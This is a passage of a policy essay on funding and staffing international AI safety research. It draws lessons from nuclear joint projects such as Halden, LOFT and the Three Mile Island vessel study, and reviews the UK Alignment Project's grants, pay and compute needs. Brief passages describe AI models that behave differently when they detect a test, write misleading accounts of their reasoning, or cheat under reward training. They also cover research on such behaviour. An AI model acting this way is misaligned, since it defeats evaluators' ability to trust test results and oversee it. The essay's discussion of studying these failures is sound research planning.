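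Staff also changed the equipment without telling customers. In at least one case, they kept two sets of drawings, one for the customer and one showing the real arrangement. One change led to a leak of contaminated water and raised some workers' radiation doses.

DSA blamed weak management and a strong financial motive, since IFE depended heavily on income from private contracts. Three of the four customers said the false data had no effect on safety, and the fourth had not answered by the time DSA finished its audit. Norway's economic crime authority dismissed complaints from both IFE and DSA without opening an investigation, according to IFE's *Økokrim dismisses formal complaint*.

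The investigators found no sign of misconduct in the joint program and attributed this to the members' full access to its results. That explanation is plausible, because specialists from 20 countries are harder to deceive than one customer. But IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* presents the absence of irregularities in the joint program as established, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from spot checks, documents and interviews.

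An AI center that tested models privately for developers would have a similar motive to please its customers. It should at least keep the original logs and let someone outside the project compare them with the published results.

#### Several reactors instead of one

In 2021, the NEA set up the Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES), which uses research reactors in several countries. Members that want a particular experiment form a core group and pay a substantial part of the experiment's cost, and only this group decides how to run it. Membership fees cover the rest of the cost, and a governing board must approve each experiment, according to NEA (2019).

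The current version, FIDES-II, has eight experimental programs for 2024–2027, according to NEA's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)*. One of them studies how heavily used fuel behaves during a sudden surge in power. It had completed its first test by July 2025, seven years after the decision to close Halden, according to ANS's *Joint NEA project performs high-burnup test* (2025).

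This arrangement would suit AI research that needs different kinds of access. A few countries could pay for a costly study at one developer without persuading every member that it was worthwhile, and the program would continue if that developer withdrew. But small members would have less influence, because only those who paid for an experiment could steer it.

### The accident tests in Idaho

Halden mainly tested fuel and materials. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was a small working reactor that let researchers reproduce a whole accident. They wanted to know whether emergency cooling would reach the fuel in time and whether computer codes could predict the result.

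The NRC ran LOFT from 1976 at a cost of about $50 million a year, then planned to stop. Other countries used its data and had no comparable facility, so the US Department of Energy asked the NEA to find partners. The NEA's members discussed the request in April 1982 and agreed in October to go ahead. IIASA's founders had needed six years to reach an agreement, but the LOFT partners already had a reactor, a staff and an agency with experience in joint projects.

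The United States pledged $55.2 million of an initial total of about $75 million. West Germany, Japan and the UK pledged $5 million each, and smaller countries gave less. With later contributions and the cost of decommissioning, the project spent more than $100 million over seven years. Each member had one seat on the management board and could send up to three specialists to Idaho.

The partners ran eight experiments between February 1983 and July 1985. In one, operators simulated a complete break in a main coolant pipe with some of the emergency cooling unavailable. The fuel cladding stayed too cool to swell, which suggested that American licensing rules were cautious for this kind of accident. The UK designed another test around the cooling it expected at Sizewell B, a planned power station. Tests with smaller breaks showed weaknesses in how computer codes calculated the separation of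 steam and water in large pipes.

In the last experiment, the partners overheated fuel to more than 1,800 °C and let severe damage continue for about four and a half minutes before flooding the fuel with water. The test produced data on how a core begins to melt and how radioactive material escapes.

The NEA's safety committee added all six cooling tests to a standard set of experiments for checking codes. Sweden used LOFT data to develop its licensing methods. The UK used the data to support the calculations behind Sizewell B's safety case, but did not expect them to form part of the plant's formal license documents.

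The partners argued over American software. Their agreement entitled each member to copies of the computer programs the project used, but the NRC later decided to give improved versions only to countries that would do some analysis in return. The management board accepted this, and all members had made arrangements by July 1984. An AI center could face a similar dispute if a member supplied an evaluation tool and then withheld its best version.

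The partners could not afford to have the American contractor analyze the later tests, so members did the work themselves and compared their codes. Fell and Modro consider this one of the project's main successes. They also conclude that international funding alone could not have built LOFT. A group of countries might similarly find it easier to extend an existing national AI laboratory than to build a new one.

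### The damaged vessel at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water after equipment failed and operators misread their instruments. Some experts at first thought the fuel was only slightly damaged. Years later, inspections showed that at least 45% of the core had melted and about 19 tonnes of molten material had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel. The vessel held, but nobody knew how close it had come to breaking.

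Eleven countries paid $9 million for a joint study of the Three Mile Island reactor vessel, which ran from 1988 to 1993, according to NEA's *Three Mile Island Reactor Pressure Vessel Investigation Project (TMI-VIP)*. The plant's operator, at its own expense, gave them 30 days to collect samples. The crew had to use special cutting tools under water, 12 meters below the platform where they stood. They collected no samples in the first half of the 30 days, then removed 15 pieces of the vessel's steel in the second.

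Laboratories in eight countries examined the steel. They compared it with similar steel that they had heated to known temperatures, since heat permanently changes the metal's structure. Rubin and Beckjord (1994) report in *Three Mile Island* that an area about a meter wide had reached roughly 1,100 °C and might have stayed that hot for half an hour. The rest of the bottom had stayed below 727 °C.

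Calculations showed that if the molten material had cooled as slowly as samples of it suggested, the vessel should have failed when operators raised the pressure. But the steel showed that the bottom of the vessel had cooled within about two hours. Water had probably run through cracks in the hardened material and along a gap between it and the vessel, and accident codes did not include this kind of cooling.

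Researchers therefore knew what to add to their codes. The study also supported instructing operators to keep supplying water and keep the pressure down in a severe accident. The result was easier to trust because laboratories in several countries got similar temperatures for the hot spot.

AI incidents could justify similar joint studies. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, which was too short for such a study. Physical evidence of an accident remains in a reactor's steel for years, but an AI developer can delete logs and old model versions. Governments that want joint investigations would have to require developers to preserve both.

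### Working with Russia after Chernobyl

Halden, LOFT and the Three Mile Island study mostly involved friendly countries. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 gave the West a reason to work with its main rival. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that operators' rule violations were the main cause. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their first assessment to put much more weight on the reactor's design faults. A government's first account of an AI accident could also be incomplete.

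After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments paid for safety improvements at Soviet-designed reactors. G7 leaders agreed on a program in Munich in 1992, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development opened a fund for the work the next year. The money paid for equipment, training simulators and better emergency procedures. Western governments also pressed for the riskiest reactors to be closed. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia agreed to close some as part of joining the European Union, while Russia modified its Chernobyl-type reactors and kept several running. Much of this was aid, and donors had more influence where a country wanted something else from them.

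The paired nuclear safety centers were closer to joint research. The US Department of Energy opened one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago in 1995, and Russia's atomic energy ministry opened a counterpart in Moscow the next year. They collected data on reactor materials and worked on codes for Soviet-designed reactors. A code that worked for American reactors might fail for Chernobyl's design, in which water flows through more than 1,600 separate fuel channels instead of one large vessel.

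Each center kept its own staff and sites, so neither country had to give foreigners permanent access to its laboratories. China and the United States could pair AI centers in the same way, with each center testing models at home and sharing its methods and results with the other. Each country would still need a way to check the other's results.

In early 1992, the directors of the American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories also visited one another's sites. Their scientists started with unclassified physics, including experiments on very strong magnetic fields, and went on to improve the protection of Russian nuclear material. The early experiments let the scientists get to know each other before they discussed more sensitive work.

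These efforts ended for different reasons. American funding for Soviet-designed reactors declined in the 2000s as planned improvements were finished. Russian security rules made laboratory visits harder, and after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Department of Energy cut back contacts. Russia stopped most joint work on securing its nuclear material, then in 2016 suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research. The NEA admitted Russia in 2013 and suspended it in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

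Halden's fuel project, like IIASA, had enough other members to continue, but joint work between two centers stops as soon as either government withdraws.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Reactor research keeps its value for a long time. Companies still run light-water reactors that work on the same principles as those of the 1970s, so a measurement from 1983 can still help check a simulation code. AI models change much faster. The eight LOFT experiments took about 28 months. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 128-fold in that time.

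A center should therefore study problems that recur from one generation of models to the next, such as why training with rewards can lead a model to cheat, rather than spend years on the faults of one model. It should also keep its tests up to date. Even then, a new training method could make some of its findings obsolete.

Regulators also gave reactor research a guaranteed use. A company can't run a power reactor without a license, and to get one, it must show that the fuel would stay within set limits in an accident. If an experiment reveals an error in the company's calculations, the regulator can make the company redo them. Most countries have no comparable license for frontier models.

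Strict licensing rules also gave power companies a reason to support the experiments. The rules made them plan for very pessimistic conditions, and when LOFT showed that fuel stayed cooler than expected, the companies could justify running their plants under less restrictive limits. Fell and Modro describe this extra operating margin as the main benefit of the data for the United States. An AI developer that faces no limit by default gains less from such research, because the results may delay its product but can't permit anything new. Governments could change this by requiring strong safeguards until tests show that a developer can safely relax them.

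Small reactors can stand in for large ones, but only if engineers account for the effects of size. LOFT had about one-fiftieth the volume of a commercial reactor. Shrinking every dimension of a vessel until its volume is 50 times smaller makes its surface only about 14 times smaller, so it loses almost four times as much heat relative to its volume. LOFT did lose too much heat, and its fuel rods were only half the normal length. Engineers could allow for these differences because they understood the physics. They tested single parts at close to full size, combined the results in a computer code, and used LOFT to check whether the code worked for a whole accident.

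AI researchers have no computer code that reliably predicts how a large model will behave from experiments on a small one. Anthropic's experiments with AI agents had mixed results when researchers applied methods from small models to larger ones. Open-weight models, the stand-ins that a center can get most easily, also lag months behind the frontier. Unlike a fuel rod, an AI model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

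AI safety researchers have one large advantage over reactor safety researchers, because they can run thousands of dangerous tests on a copy of a frontier model, in a secure environment, without damaging the original. A full-scale accident test would ruin a power plant. If developers gave a center access to the real model, it could study many questions without a substitute.

Since 1973, the NEA has run exercises in which teams use their computer codes to predict the results of major accident experiments. An AI center without access to frontier models could use a similar exercise to find out how well small models represent large ones. It could ask several teams to predict, from work on open-weight models, how much a safeguard would reduce cheating in a frontier model. The developer would then run the test and publish the result next to the predictions. If the teams were often wrong, governments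 would know not to rely on small-model studies when deciding whether a frontier model is safe.

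## Can countries fund alignment research together without a common laboratory?

Much alignment research needs only researchers, computers and models that anyone can download, whereas the partners in Idaho needed a reactor. Governments can pay for this work through grants to people who already have employers. The best test of this approach so far is the Alignment Project, a grant fund that UK AISI launched on July 30, 2025.

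### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The fund started with a little over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the fund's first backers, including Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, and several foundations and investors. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and others joined, which raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of that.

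The backers contribute different things. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic and AWS provide compute. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reports that Canada contributes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization.

| Backer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | Money, administration, and researchers who advise grant holders |
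| Canada's AI safety institute, through CIFAR | Up to $1 million, for research in Canada |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| AWS | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Compute |
| Private investors | Venture capital for companies, in exchange for shares |

The announcements give no separate amounts for the other backers, including Microsoft and Australia.

Canada's money is only for Canadian research, so the fund is not a single pool. Earmarking like this can somewhat lower the quality of the research funded. Suppose two countries each pay for five grants, a joint panel ranks all the proposals, and seven of the ten best come from the first country. A single pool would fund those ten. If each country pays only for its own researchers, two of the seven lose out to weaker proposals from the second country. The loss is modest, and a parliament may be much more willing to approve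 money that will be spent in its own country.

Earmarking could also let rivals fund research together. The United States and China could draw up a list of research questions, review proposals jointly, and each pay its own scientists, so that no money would pass between them. They would still have to agree on the questions and the reviewers.

The Alignment Project has not tried anything that difficult. Its government backers are the UK, Canada and Australia, which are close allies. The US government is not a backer, although Transformer notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the launch. Researchers at Stanford, Yale and MIT have won grants anyway, and American companies and foundations contribute to the fund.

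### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 8% of the total. The grant recipients work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The process was fast, and the UK government announced the 60 grants less than seven months after the launch. According to the schedule in UK AISI's *How to apply*, applicants had six weeks to send in a short proposal, and UK AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. Each shortlisted team then worked for about three weeks with a "research sponsor," a UK AISI researcher who helped improve the plan and the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors did not sit on the panel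 that assessed the final proposals, so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to write.

Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average of £450,000. This is rough because it's unclear what the total includes. In February, the UK government described the £27 million as money available for research. UK AISI later wrote that it had awarded more than that amount in the first round alone. The AWS credits are probably additional, since Davidson lists them separately from the original £15 million. If the £27 million includes £5 million in credits, the average falls to about £367,000. Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

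The Canadian grants are well below the average. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. That is about £123,000 a year if the figure is in US dollars, and less if it is in Canadian dollars.

The field seems to be limited more by money than by a lack of good ideas. At an average of £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the £12 million that arrived later paid for the other 27. UK AISI found uses for the extra money without issuing a new call for proposals. It also turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million more at the same average. Some of them probably deserved rejection, but the fund could likely have spent a good deal more on sensible work.

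### What the grant holders study

The projects vary a lot in subject and method. Besides the Stanford work on predictable training and the economists' work on controlling AI systems, they include an attempt by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to build a safer kind of AI called Scientist AI. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency to pursue goals as possible. Another part tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it, to help the system separate fact from opinion.

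A readable exchange between the two components would make the system easier to supervise only if it reflected what they were actually computing. Employees at some companies say their newest models already write misleading accounts of their reasoning, so LawZero would have to test its system for this.

A team in Tübingen, Germany, studies whether models can tell when they are being tested, and how to stop them from behaving differently when they can. The ELLIS Institute (2026) says the grant will pay five researchers to work on this full time for two years. They plan to publish their tests, their methods for reading and changing a model's internal states, and recipes for deliberately training models that behave differently when tested. A center could use all of these to study an unreleased model.

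One of the Canadian projects deals with failures that are too rare to find by ordinary testing. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta wants to apply statistical tools designed for rare events. Brooks reports that these tools are underused in evaluating language models.

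One standard tool for estimating how often a rare event happens splits the event into steps. Suppose an AI agent leaks a password only if it ignores an instruction, then opens a private file, and then sends the contents to a stranger. If each step happens once in 100 attempts, given the step before, the leak happens once in a million. A researcher can run the agent 10,000 times and save the roughly 100 runs in which it ignores the instruction. Restarting from those saved points 10,000 times gives about 100 runs in which it opens the file, and another 10,000 restarts from there give about 100 leaks. In the ideal case, the researcher can estimate the leak rate from these 30,000 runs to within about 17%. Ordinary testing would need more than 30 million runs for the same precision. But the method can badly underestimate the risk if the model also leaks passwords in some way the researcher did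 not think of.

Yonatan Kahn, at the University of Toronto, wants to train models on simulated data from particle physics. With ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which underlying facts a model should have learned. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true values, such as a particle's mass, and can check whether the model found them or only learned a shortcut that gives similar answers. This is basic research on how AI systems learn, so its use for safety is less direct, and it carries some risk of advancing AI capabilities.

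Two Stanford projects are also basic research. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Benjamin Van Roy will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and a team led by John Duchi will study what data a model needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

These announcements describe plans, and the German grant runs until about early 2028, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results. Several of the projects would fit badly into a central laboratory, because a particle physicist or an economist is unlikely to leave a university for a year of work on alignment.

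### The limits of short grants

UK AISI recommended that projects it paid for directly last four to six months, and that others last six to 24 months. It also expected work to start about two weeks after both sides signed the agreement. Applicants complained that this left no time to hire. UK AISI replied that they could build recruitment into their schedules, and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team needed time to hire. Still, a six-month grant suits a group that already has the right people, and it is too short to support a doctoral student for four years.

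The fund's other terms make it hard to build anything lasting. The fund does not pay for staff training, or for equipment that would mainly serve a team after its project ends. It normally pays at the end of each month, once researchers have reported on their progress. A university can easily wait for the money, but a small nonprofit that spends £40,000 a month needs savings or a loan to get started. If a lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

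The work is also spread across separate teams. A research sponsor typically calls each team once a month and can tell it about related projects, but nobody can order two teams to combine their experiments or move staff from a failing project to a promising one. A center's director could do both. This lack of central direction may not matter much for theoretical work, which benefits from many people trying different ideas. It matters more for projects such as an experiment on how deception develops during training, which may need the same engineers and chips for years.

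Grant holders get no right to examine frontier models, either. They can receive credits for cloud computing and for using models through an interface, which gives them roughly the same access as a paying customer. Several backers develop AI models and could contribute by giving a few teams deeper access. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, however, OpenAI says that frontier developers are especially well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and that it wants outsiders to explore theory and unusual ideas.

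That fairly describes the current situation, and outsiders probably do have an advantage in some theoretical work. But if everyone accepted it as the plan, companies would do nearly all the research on their own most advanced models. A fund would then leave open one of the main gaps that a center with negotiated access could fill.

### What happened to the second round

In February 2026, the UK government said that a second round would open that summer. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer as the expected date. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

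UK AISI did not give a reason in the notice. A lack of money is one possible explanation. If the first round used the whole £27 million, as UK AISI's wording suggests, a second round would have needed new contributions.

The fund may also have lost people it depended on. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team had joined members of Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, to start a nonprofit called Sequent, now called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist when the fund began, is a cofounder, according to an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. UK AISI's researchers had reviewed the first proposals and advised the applicants, so losing some of them would have made another round harder to run. The timing fits, but nobody involved has publicly confirmed that this was the cause.

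UK AISI's older grants are not a close substitute. Its Challenge Fund pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project and is open to researchers worldwide, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The fund concentrates on security problems such as cyberattacks and misuse. Another program has funded 20 projects on the risks of AI in areas like finance, health care and energy.

Whatever the reason, the episode shows a weakness of funds that depend on one national institute. No treaty or permanent budget committed the backers to a second round, and a single host could cancel it by changing a notice on a website. Researchers who had left other work to enter the field, or had planned to apply in the summer, had to look elsewhere for funding. Halden's members, by contrast, renewed their agreement every three years for decades. An alignment fund could adopt a similar arrangement, with members promising contributions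 for three years at a time and a small secretariat that does not belong to any one country.

### Larger and smaller funds

National and private programs can be much bigger than the Alignment Project, an international fund of £27 million. ARIA, one of the British agencies that support the project, has its own £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. DeepMind's budget before its 2023 merger was about £1 billion a year, about 37 times the size of the fund. DIGIT, a technology news site, calls £27 million a "rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development.

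The Alignment Project looks larger when compared with other spending on alignment research outside the companies. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. By that estimate, the Alignment Project's first round was about three times as large as Open Philanthropy's spending that year.

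Charitable funding has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has approved $160 million for Resolution. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as the foundation's largest AI safety grant ever. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, the full amount is about £119 million, more than four times what the whole coalition raised.

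Resolution's founders plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches in one organization and to invest heavily in automating the research. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* argues that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to provide confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will turn out well. The founders' plan resembles a common institute more than a grant fund, but without member governments. Resolution is also starting with only one funder, and could suffer badly if that foundation changed its priorities. Part of the foundation's grant will pay for good alignment research elsewhere, which might help a few people who had hoped to apply to UK AISI.

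The AI Safety Fund is a smaller international example, with a little over $10 million. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the second group of projects came from more than 100 proposals. Several of the projects measure dangerous AI abilities. For example, Morgan State University will compare how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and SecureBio will test whether AI agents can do tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. The University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents regulate one another through sanctions.

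The industry fund shows that researchers in different countries can share a source of funding without any government taking part. But its projects are closer to what the national institutes already do, and companies have more control over it than over the Alignment Project.

### Company money in public research

There is a good case for making AI companies pay for some of this research, because they profit from the systems that create the risks. But researchers who depend on a company's money, or hope to get some later, may avoid questions that could embarrass it.

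OpenAI replies that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only let UK AISI fund more of the projects that experts had already reviewed. This is fairly convincing for the first round, because OpenAI was not listed among the backers at the launch and announced its grant when the selection was almost over. It also paid into a shared fund, unlike the private customers at Halden, who each ordered and paid for their own tests.

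The reply would be less convincing for later funding rounds. A fund that hopes for another £5.6 million has a reason to keep OpenAI happy, even if the company never asks for anything. UK AISI's rules also give funders more influence than a fully separate process would, because certain backers can add their own scoring of proposals. Any limits on publication depend on who funds the project, and researchers should check with the funder before releasing results. There's no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has used these rules to favor or block anyone. But a researcher who wants to show that a backer's safety method fails would be safer with a written right to publish.

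The German project on test awareness is an encouraging sign. Companies might have preferred to avoid the subject, because their own safety results become less reliable if models behave better when they detect a test. But the ELLIS Institute names the UK's science department as the source of its grant, so this project may not have needed company money.

Venture capital investors in an alignment company want it to make money, and may want it to keep a useful method secret. The Alignment Project's grants are better for sharing methods because, although researchers own what they invent, the project gets a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others. A government that wants every developer to use a new safeguard should therefore pay for it with a grant.

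The backers also have ties to the fund's advisers. The advisory board, which guides the research focus, includes Zico Kolter, who was also on OpenAI's board at the launch, and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Bengio is also a member, and LawZero received one of the grants. A separate panel assessed the proposals, and UK AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, so these ties do not show favoritism. In a field this small, a board without them would probably lack expertise. The fund could still publish who stayed out of which decisions. For future contributions, companies could promise several years of funding in advance and have no right to score proposals or control publication.

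## Could a public center hire the researchers and secure the compute?

The Alignment Project pays people who already have employers, while a center would have to hire its own staff and find chips for them. UK AISI's experience is the best evidence on whether a public body can do both.

### UK AISI's staff, budget and pay

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in an older description. It has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. The equivalent US agency gets $10 million (about £7.5 million) a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026, the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It's unclear how many years this money has to last, but if spread over three years, it would raise the yearly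 budget to about £106 million.

*Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job advertisement that closed in September 2026, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the civil service base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, or about £21,600 at that level. Without the allowance, the top salary would be about half as much, so an international center with fixed pay grades would probably need a similar exception.

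An earlier advertisement, reposted on Jobijoba, had the same £145,000 maximum salary but a lower base, so the government has since moved some of the allowance into the base.

AI companies pay considerably more. In 2025, research jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States often paid a base salary above $300,000 (about £224,000), plus company shares that could be worth more than the salary. The freelance researchers who competed with Anthropic's AI agents earned $150 an hour, or about £200,000 for 1,800 hours, though freelancers usually pay for their own holidays and pensions.

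UK AISI has still attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Keeping senior staff has been harder. Irving and others left for Resolution, and AISI lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. Leung gave up her full-time post for personal reasons but stayed as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Neither Irving nor Leung went to a frontier developer, but they are only two well-known people, and junior researchers under financial pressure may choose differently.

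### What a center can offer instead of a company salary

Some researchers accept less money to do work they consider more important. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team in 2026 to join METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He said he made the decision because the stakes were so high, according to The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that Bilal Chughtai also left DeepMind's safety work and planned to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk.

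A center might not attract the same people. METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, so Engels could leave the companies and still study their newest models. UK AISI advertises pre-release access to frontier models as a reason to work there. If a center loses access to new models, as UK AISI did for a time in September, it may also lose job applicants.

Researchers at a center could also choose questions without worrying about a product. UK AISI promises this, along with chances to publish and five days a year for learning. An international center could go further and give staff a written right to publish, subject only to a short security review. This would matter most to university researchers, whose careers depend on publications.

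Secondments would attract people who don't want to leave their jobs for good. A professor could spend two years at the center while the university kept the post open. The center would get expertise it could not afford permanently, but it would have to plan for losing people just as they had learned its systems.

An intergovernmental center could have a large tax advantage, because member states usually exempt the staff of such organizations from national income tax. At UK rates for 2025–26, a person who earns £145,000, UK AISI's top pay level, takes home about £88,600 after income tax and national insurance. Taking home the full £145,000 would require a taxed salary of about £251,000. A tax-free salary of £145,000 would therefore be worth more than a taxed one of £224,000, not counting company shares.

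The benefit of a tax exemption would often be smaller in practice. CERN and some other organizations charge an internal tax, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Governments would also have to grant the exemption by treaty or law, and a center founded quickly as a nonprofit might not get one.

### Visas, nationality and security clearance

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. For its non-technical jobs, civil service rules generally require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. An international center could avoid these rules if its host country agreed to admit anyone it hired, as host countries usually do for intergovernmental organizations.

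Security clearance is a bigger obstacle. Britain's counter-terrorism check and secret-level clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from Brazil to London can start on ordinary projects at once but may have to wait two years to work on sensitive ones. Requirements vary by job. The 2026 advertisement called for a basic check and listed eligibility for the counter-terrorism check as strongly preferred, while the earlier one required secret-level clearance.

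A center with many members would also have to decide which countries' security clearances to accept. The United States might not accept a French clearance for work on a model's cyberattack skills, and neither country would accept a Chinese one. The center could assign such work to a small team that meets the strictest member's rules and keep everyone else on open research. This would solve the staffing problem, but members whose citizens could never join the small team would have reason to complain.

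### Would a center take researchers from where they are most useful?

Ho and colleagues raise a more basic objection to hiring the best people. They worry that a center would take safety researchers away from the developers of frontier models. Those developers need their own safety experts, and if a center hires the person who would have noticed a fault before a launch, its research may not make up for the loss.

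A public center would be hiring from a small field. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety. A center of 200 would have needed a third of them, though the field has probably grown since. Many work for a few companies and nonprofits around San Francisco and London, so a center elsewhere would have to persuade people to move.

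The harm depends on where the center's recruits come from. Suppose a safety researcher produces 1 unit of useful work a year at a developer, 0.7 at the center, and 0.5 at a university with few chips. Suppose also that the center hires 60 people from developers, 60 from universities, and 80 who have never worked on safety.

| Recruits | Work before | Work at the center | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
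| 60 from developers | 60 | 42 | −18 |
| 60 from universities | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| 80 new to the field | 0 | 56 | +56 |
| Total | 90 | 140 | +50 |

The center would report 140 units of work, but the world would gain only 50. If all 200 recruits came from developers and nobody replaced them, the world would lose 60. But developers would replace some of the people they lost, so the loss would be smaller. The best way to avoid the problem is still to recruit mainly from other fields and universities. This looks feasible, since the Alignment Project drew far more applicants than it could fund.

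Ho and colleagues suggest giving developers' safety researchers dual appointments or advisory roles at the center. A researcher could spend three days a week at a company and two at the center, and keep seeing new models during development. This would work well for developing general methods but badly for judging the company's own models, because the researcher would probably own shares in the company and have a manager there. Company secrecy rules could also make it risky to discuss a new model's recent behavior.

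The reverse arrangement avoids most of these conflicts. The center employs the researcher and places them inside a developer for six months at a time, as METR does at Anthropic. The developer still needs its own safety staff, but the center's researcher learns how frontier models are developed without depending on the company for a salary.

Ho and colleagues also expect the objection to weaken if AI safety practice becomes a profession separate from research and development. Developers would then have staff who apply established safety methods, as hospitals have staff who control infections, and the people who invent the methods could work elsewhere. The field has not reached that point, since researchers still find new kinds of faults in new models.

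### How much compute safety research needs

Some studies need far more chips than others. The examples below assume an open-weight model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and chips with 141 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's H200.

The model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. Eight chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves little room for the text the model is working on, so a researcher would want about 16 chips to run it.

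Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The usual method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including the weight itself, the correction to it and running averages of past corrections. For a model with a trillion weights, that is 16,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 114 chips. Another method needs less memory because it keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. If the add-on has 1% as many weights as the model, the total is about 1,160 gigabytes, and 16 chips are again enough.

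**Interpreting a model's internals** takes little more computing than running the model, but a lot of storage. Suppose the network has 60 layers and each produces 7,000 numbers for every piece of text. At two bytes a number, one piece produces 840 kilobytes, and a billion pieces produce 840 terabytes. Researchers therefore usually save the numbers from only a few layers or for only a sample of the text.

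By a common rule, training a model from scratch takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A small model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens needs 8.4 × 10²² operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 58,000 hours, so 500 chips would take about five days. At £2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about £117,000. To find out which part of the training data causes a fault, a center might train ten versions, for about £1.2 million.

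Training a frontier model is far more expensive. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 350 million chip-hours on the same chips and cost roughly £700 million. A safety center does not have to train such a model, but it also can't repeat a developer's training run to find the cause of a fault.

### Public and private machines

Several public supercomputers are large enough for most of these studies. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, is part of the UK's AI Research Resource. UK AISI has priority access to the machines in that group. Germany's JUPITER is the largest supercomputer in Europe, and researchers across the continent can apply for time on it.

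| Machine | Main users | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | Researchers in the UK | 5,448 | About 5 megawatts |
| Alps, Switzerland | Swiss researchers and partners | About 10,700 | About 7 megawatts |
| JUPITER, Germany | Researchers in Europe | About 24,000 | About 16 megawatts |
| Colossus, US, in mid-2025 | xAI | About 200,000 | About 300 megawatts |

xAI's Colossus had about 37 times as many chips as Isambard-AI, and companies have gone on to build larger clusters. If Isambard-AI did nothing else, it would need more than seven years for the frontier training run in the example. But it could run 340 copies of the trillion-weight model at once.

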